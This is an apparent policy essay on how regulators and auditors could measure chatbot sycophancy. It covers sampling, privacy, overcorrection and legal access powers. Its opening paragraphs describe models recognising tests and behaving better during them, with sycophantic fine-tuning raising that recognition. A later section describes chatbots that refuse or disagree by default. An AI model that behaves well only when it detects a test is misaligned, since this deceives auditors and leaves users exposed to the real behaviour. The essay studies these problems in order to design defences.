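Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish test transcripts from real conversations. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each closed developer did best. The researchers asked the models directly, so the result doesn't show that a model would make this distinction unprompted or behave differently if it did. But if some models do behave differently when they detect a test, their scores become "optimistic upper bounds", as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) puts it in a study of 37 open models.

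Sycophantic models may be especially good at recognising tests and behaving differently during them. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that four models tended to recognise tests more often after fine-tuning on sycophantic data, and the increase was statistically significant in three. A model that has learned to predict what people want may also predict what a tester wants. If the tester seems to want candour, the model might be candid only during the test.

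A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If a model recognises a share q of the test prompts and behaves better on those, then

measured sensitivity = q × (sensitivity when it recognises a test) + (1 − q) × (sensitivity when it doesn't).

A chatbot might have a preference sensitivity of 12 points in ordinary use but only 2 when it detects a test. If it detects 70% of the audit prompts as tests, its average score is 5 points. If the auditor makes the prompts more realistic and it detects only 35%, its average score rises to 8.5.

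Making tests more realistic does seem to help. Petri is an open-source tool that uses one AI model to hold test conversations with another. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the test scenarios and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back for revision. These changes led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models said they were in a test. Anthropic had no firm evidence about models that recognise a test without saying so. An add-on to the next version runs tests with a model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. Paired prompts may have an advantage here, because a message such as "I really hope you'll say yes" looks like something any user might write.

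The company can cheat too, by connecting an auditor's account to a more candid version of the chatbot. Volkswagen did something similar with software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. Auditors can make this difficult by using ordinary consumer accounts and comparing the answers with those real users receive.

#### Choosing the users and the month

A developer that chooses whom to measure can report on new users who have no saved history and ask one question each. Matching user profiles raise inappropriate agreement, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an earlier conversation containing personal details raises it even when the details belong to someone else. Most of the failures in FIGS also came after the first reply. A company that measured only fresh, short conversations could therefore honestly report a low figure that doesn't match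 what most of its regular users experience.

A developer could also meet a limit by reporting only its best month. Suppose a chatbot's true preference sensitivity is 8 points and monthly measurements vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of 12 such measurements will on average be about 4.7 points, which is 1.63 standard deviations below the true value. Reporting that month would meet a limit of 5 without any change to the chatbot.

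Georgetown Law criticised OpenAI for a milder version of this problem. In 2025 the company published figures on users who showed signs of mental health problems, but it had chosen the categories itself and warned that later figures "may not be directly comparable". Georgetown Law called for consistent criteria over time and for companies to publish how session length affects sycophancy. A regulator should go further and set the population, dates and method before the developer sees any results. It should also require separate figures for long conversations, users with saved memories and people who seem vulnerable.

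Sampling real conversations at random is the best protection against both test recognition and selective reporting. An auditor could take conversations in which the user revealed which answer they hoped for, remove the hint, have the model answer again and compare the two answers. This measures preference sensitivity on the questions people actually ask. It is difficult to remove a hint without also removing evidence, especially in a long conversation, so people would have to check some of the edits by hand.

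Conversations with chatbots can be very private, so nobody should hand them to researchers in bulk. The auditor's software could run on the developer's servers, delete names and other identifying details, and release only totals. Adding random noise to the totals, a method called differential privacy, would make it hard to tell whether any particular person was in the sample. For a sample of 10,000 people with one conversation each, noise with a standard deviation of 14 conversations would give strong protection and change the reported rate by about 0.14 percentage points. This protects people when the auditor publishes the results, but someone may still have to read a few conversations to check that the software works, and those users should have given permission.

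#### Overcorrection

A developer can reduce sycophancy to zero by training its chatbot to disagree with everyone. Stanford Law School's proposed test treats this as a defect. It also counts a refusal to engage as an answer; otherwise, a chatbot could pass by declining every awkward question.

An invented example shows why both errors need a score.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a user's wrong claim | 20% | 5% |
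| Rejects a user's correct claim | 4% | 25% |
| Total errors if users are right 80% of the time | 7.2% | 21% |

A test that counted only endorsements of wrong claims would rank B higher, although B makes nearly three times as many mistakes. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. When the question is about the dose of a medicine, endorsing a wrong claim may be so dangerous that B is the better choice, but a writing tutor that rejects a quarter of its students' correct sentences is useless.

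Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grading method records strong challenges to valid claims separately from inappropriate agreement. The AI grader matched the human labellers' majority verdict on 92% of 299 examples. That 8% error rate is tolerable for comparing models but too high for deciding whether a single reply broke the law.

A regulator should also measure warmth, since some FIGS models became colder when instructed to put accuracy first. Each extra score makes it harder for a developer to improve its result by making the chatbot worse in some other way, but it also makes the rule more expensive to apply and gives the parties more to dispute.

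### Who can audit now

Developers have the most access to their own models but are the least independent auditors. Anthropic has used its tool Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, including for sycophancy. When Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest sycophancy score of the models tested, at about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest, at about 0.037. Readers had reason to be careful about these results because Anthropic's tool ranked its newest model first, although it also ranked one of its older models near the bottom.

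Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people outside the company will trust the results. Anyone with API access to a model can run Petri on it. In version 2.0, an AI auditor worked through 181 scenarios, and other models judged the transcripts. The scores are useful only for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many scenarios provoke the behaviour, so a legislature couldn't sensibly write a maximum Petri score into a statute. Petri also can't show what a developer rewarded in training or what happened to users.

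Regulators can demand documents that researchers can't. State attorneys general can usually issue civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, when they suspect a breach of consumer law. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions without suspecting them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power on seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, and asked how they made money from engagement and tested for harm. The answers could supply much of the evidence needed to apply an intent rule, but the FTC doesn't have to publish them.

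The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents from providers of general-purpose AI models. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. These powers are better suited to investigating how a developer trained its model than to studying what happened to users.

Researchers may be able to study users under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including serious harm to mental well-being. However, it covers a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the chatbot, or a service that includes it, as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Even then, a company can object that sharing the data would expose trade secrets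 or endanger security.

Outside these laws, independent auditors need a company's permission. The attorneys general asked developers to admit such auditors, to publicly log incidents and the specific changes to training data that followed, and to protect employees who report sycophancy.

### The two tests side by side

| | Training intent | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Reward specifications, training data, release records and internal messages | Paired answers to show sycophancy; experiments or follow-up data to show harm to users |
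| Access needed | The company's files, through a regulator, a court or a whistleblower | An ordinary account for answers; the company's usage data for rare or long-term harm |
| Cheapest evasion | Reward users' ratings instead of retention, and never test for flattery | Train on the published test |
| Likeliest wrongful finding | That a company planned to flatter users when it only wanted to satisfy them | That a chatbot is sycophantic when the user was right or the hint contained real evidence |
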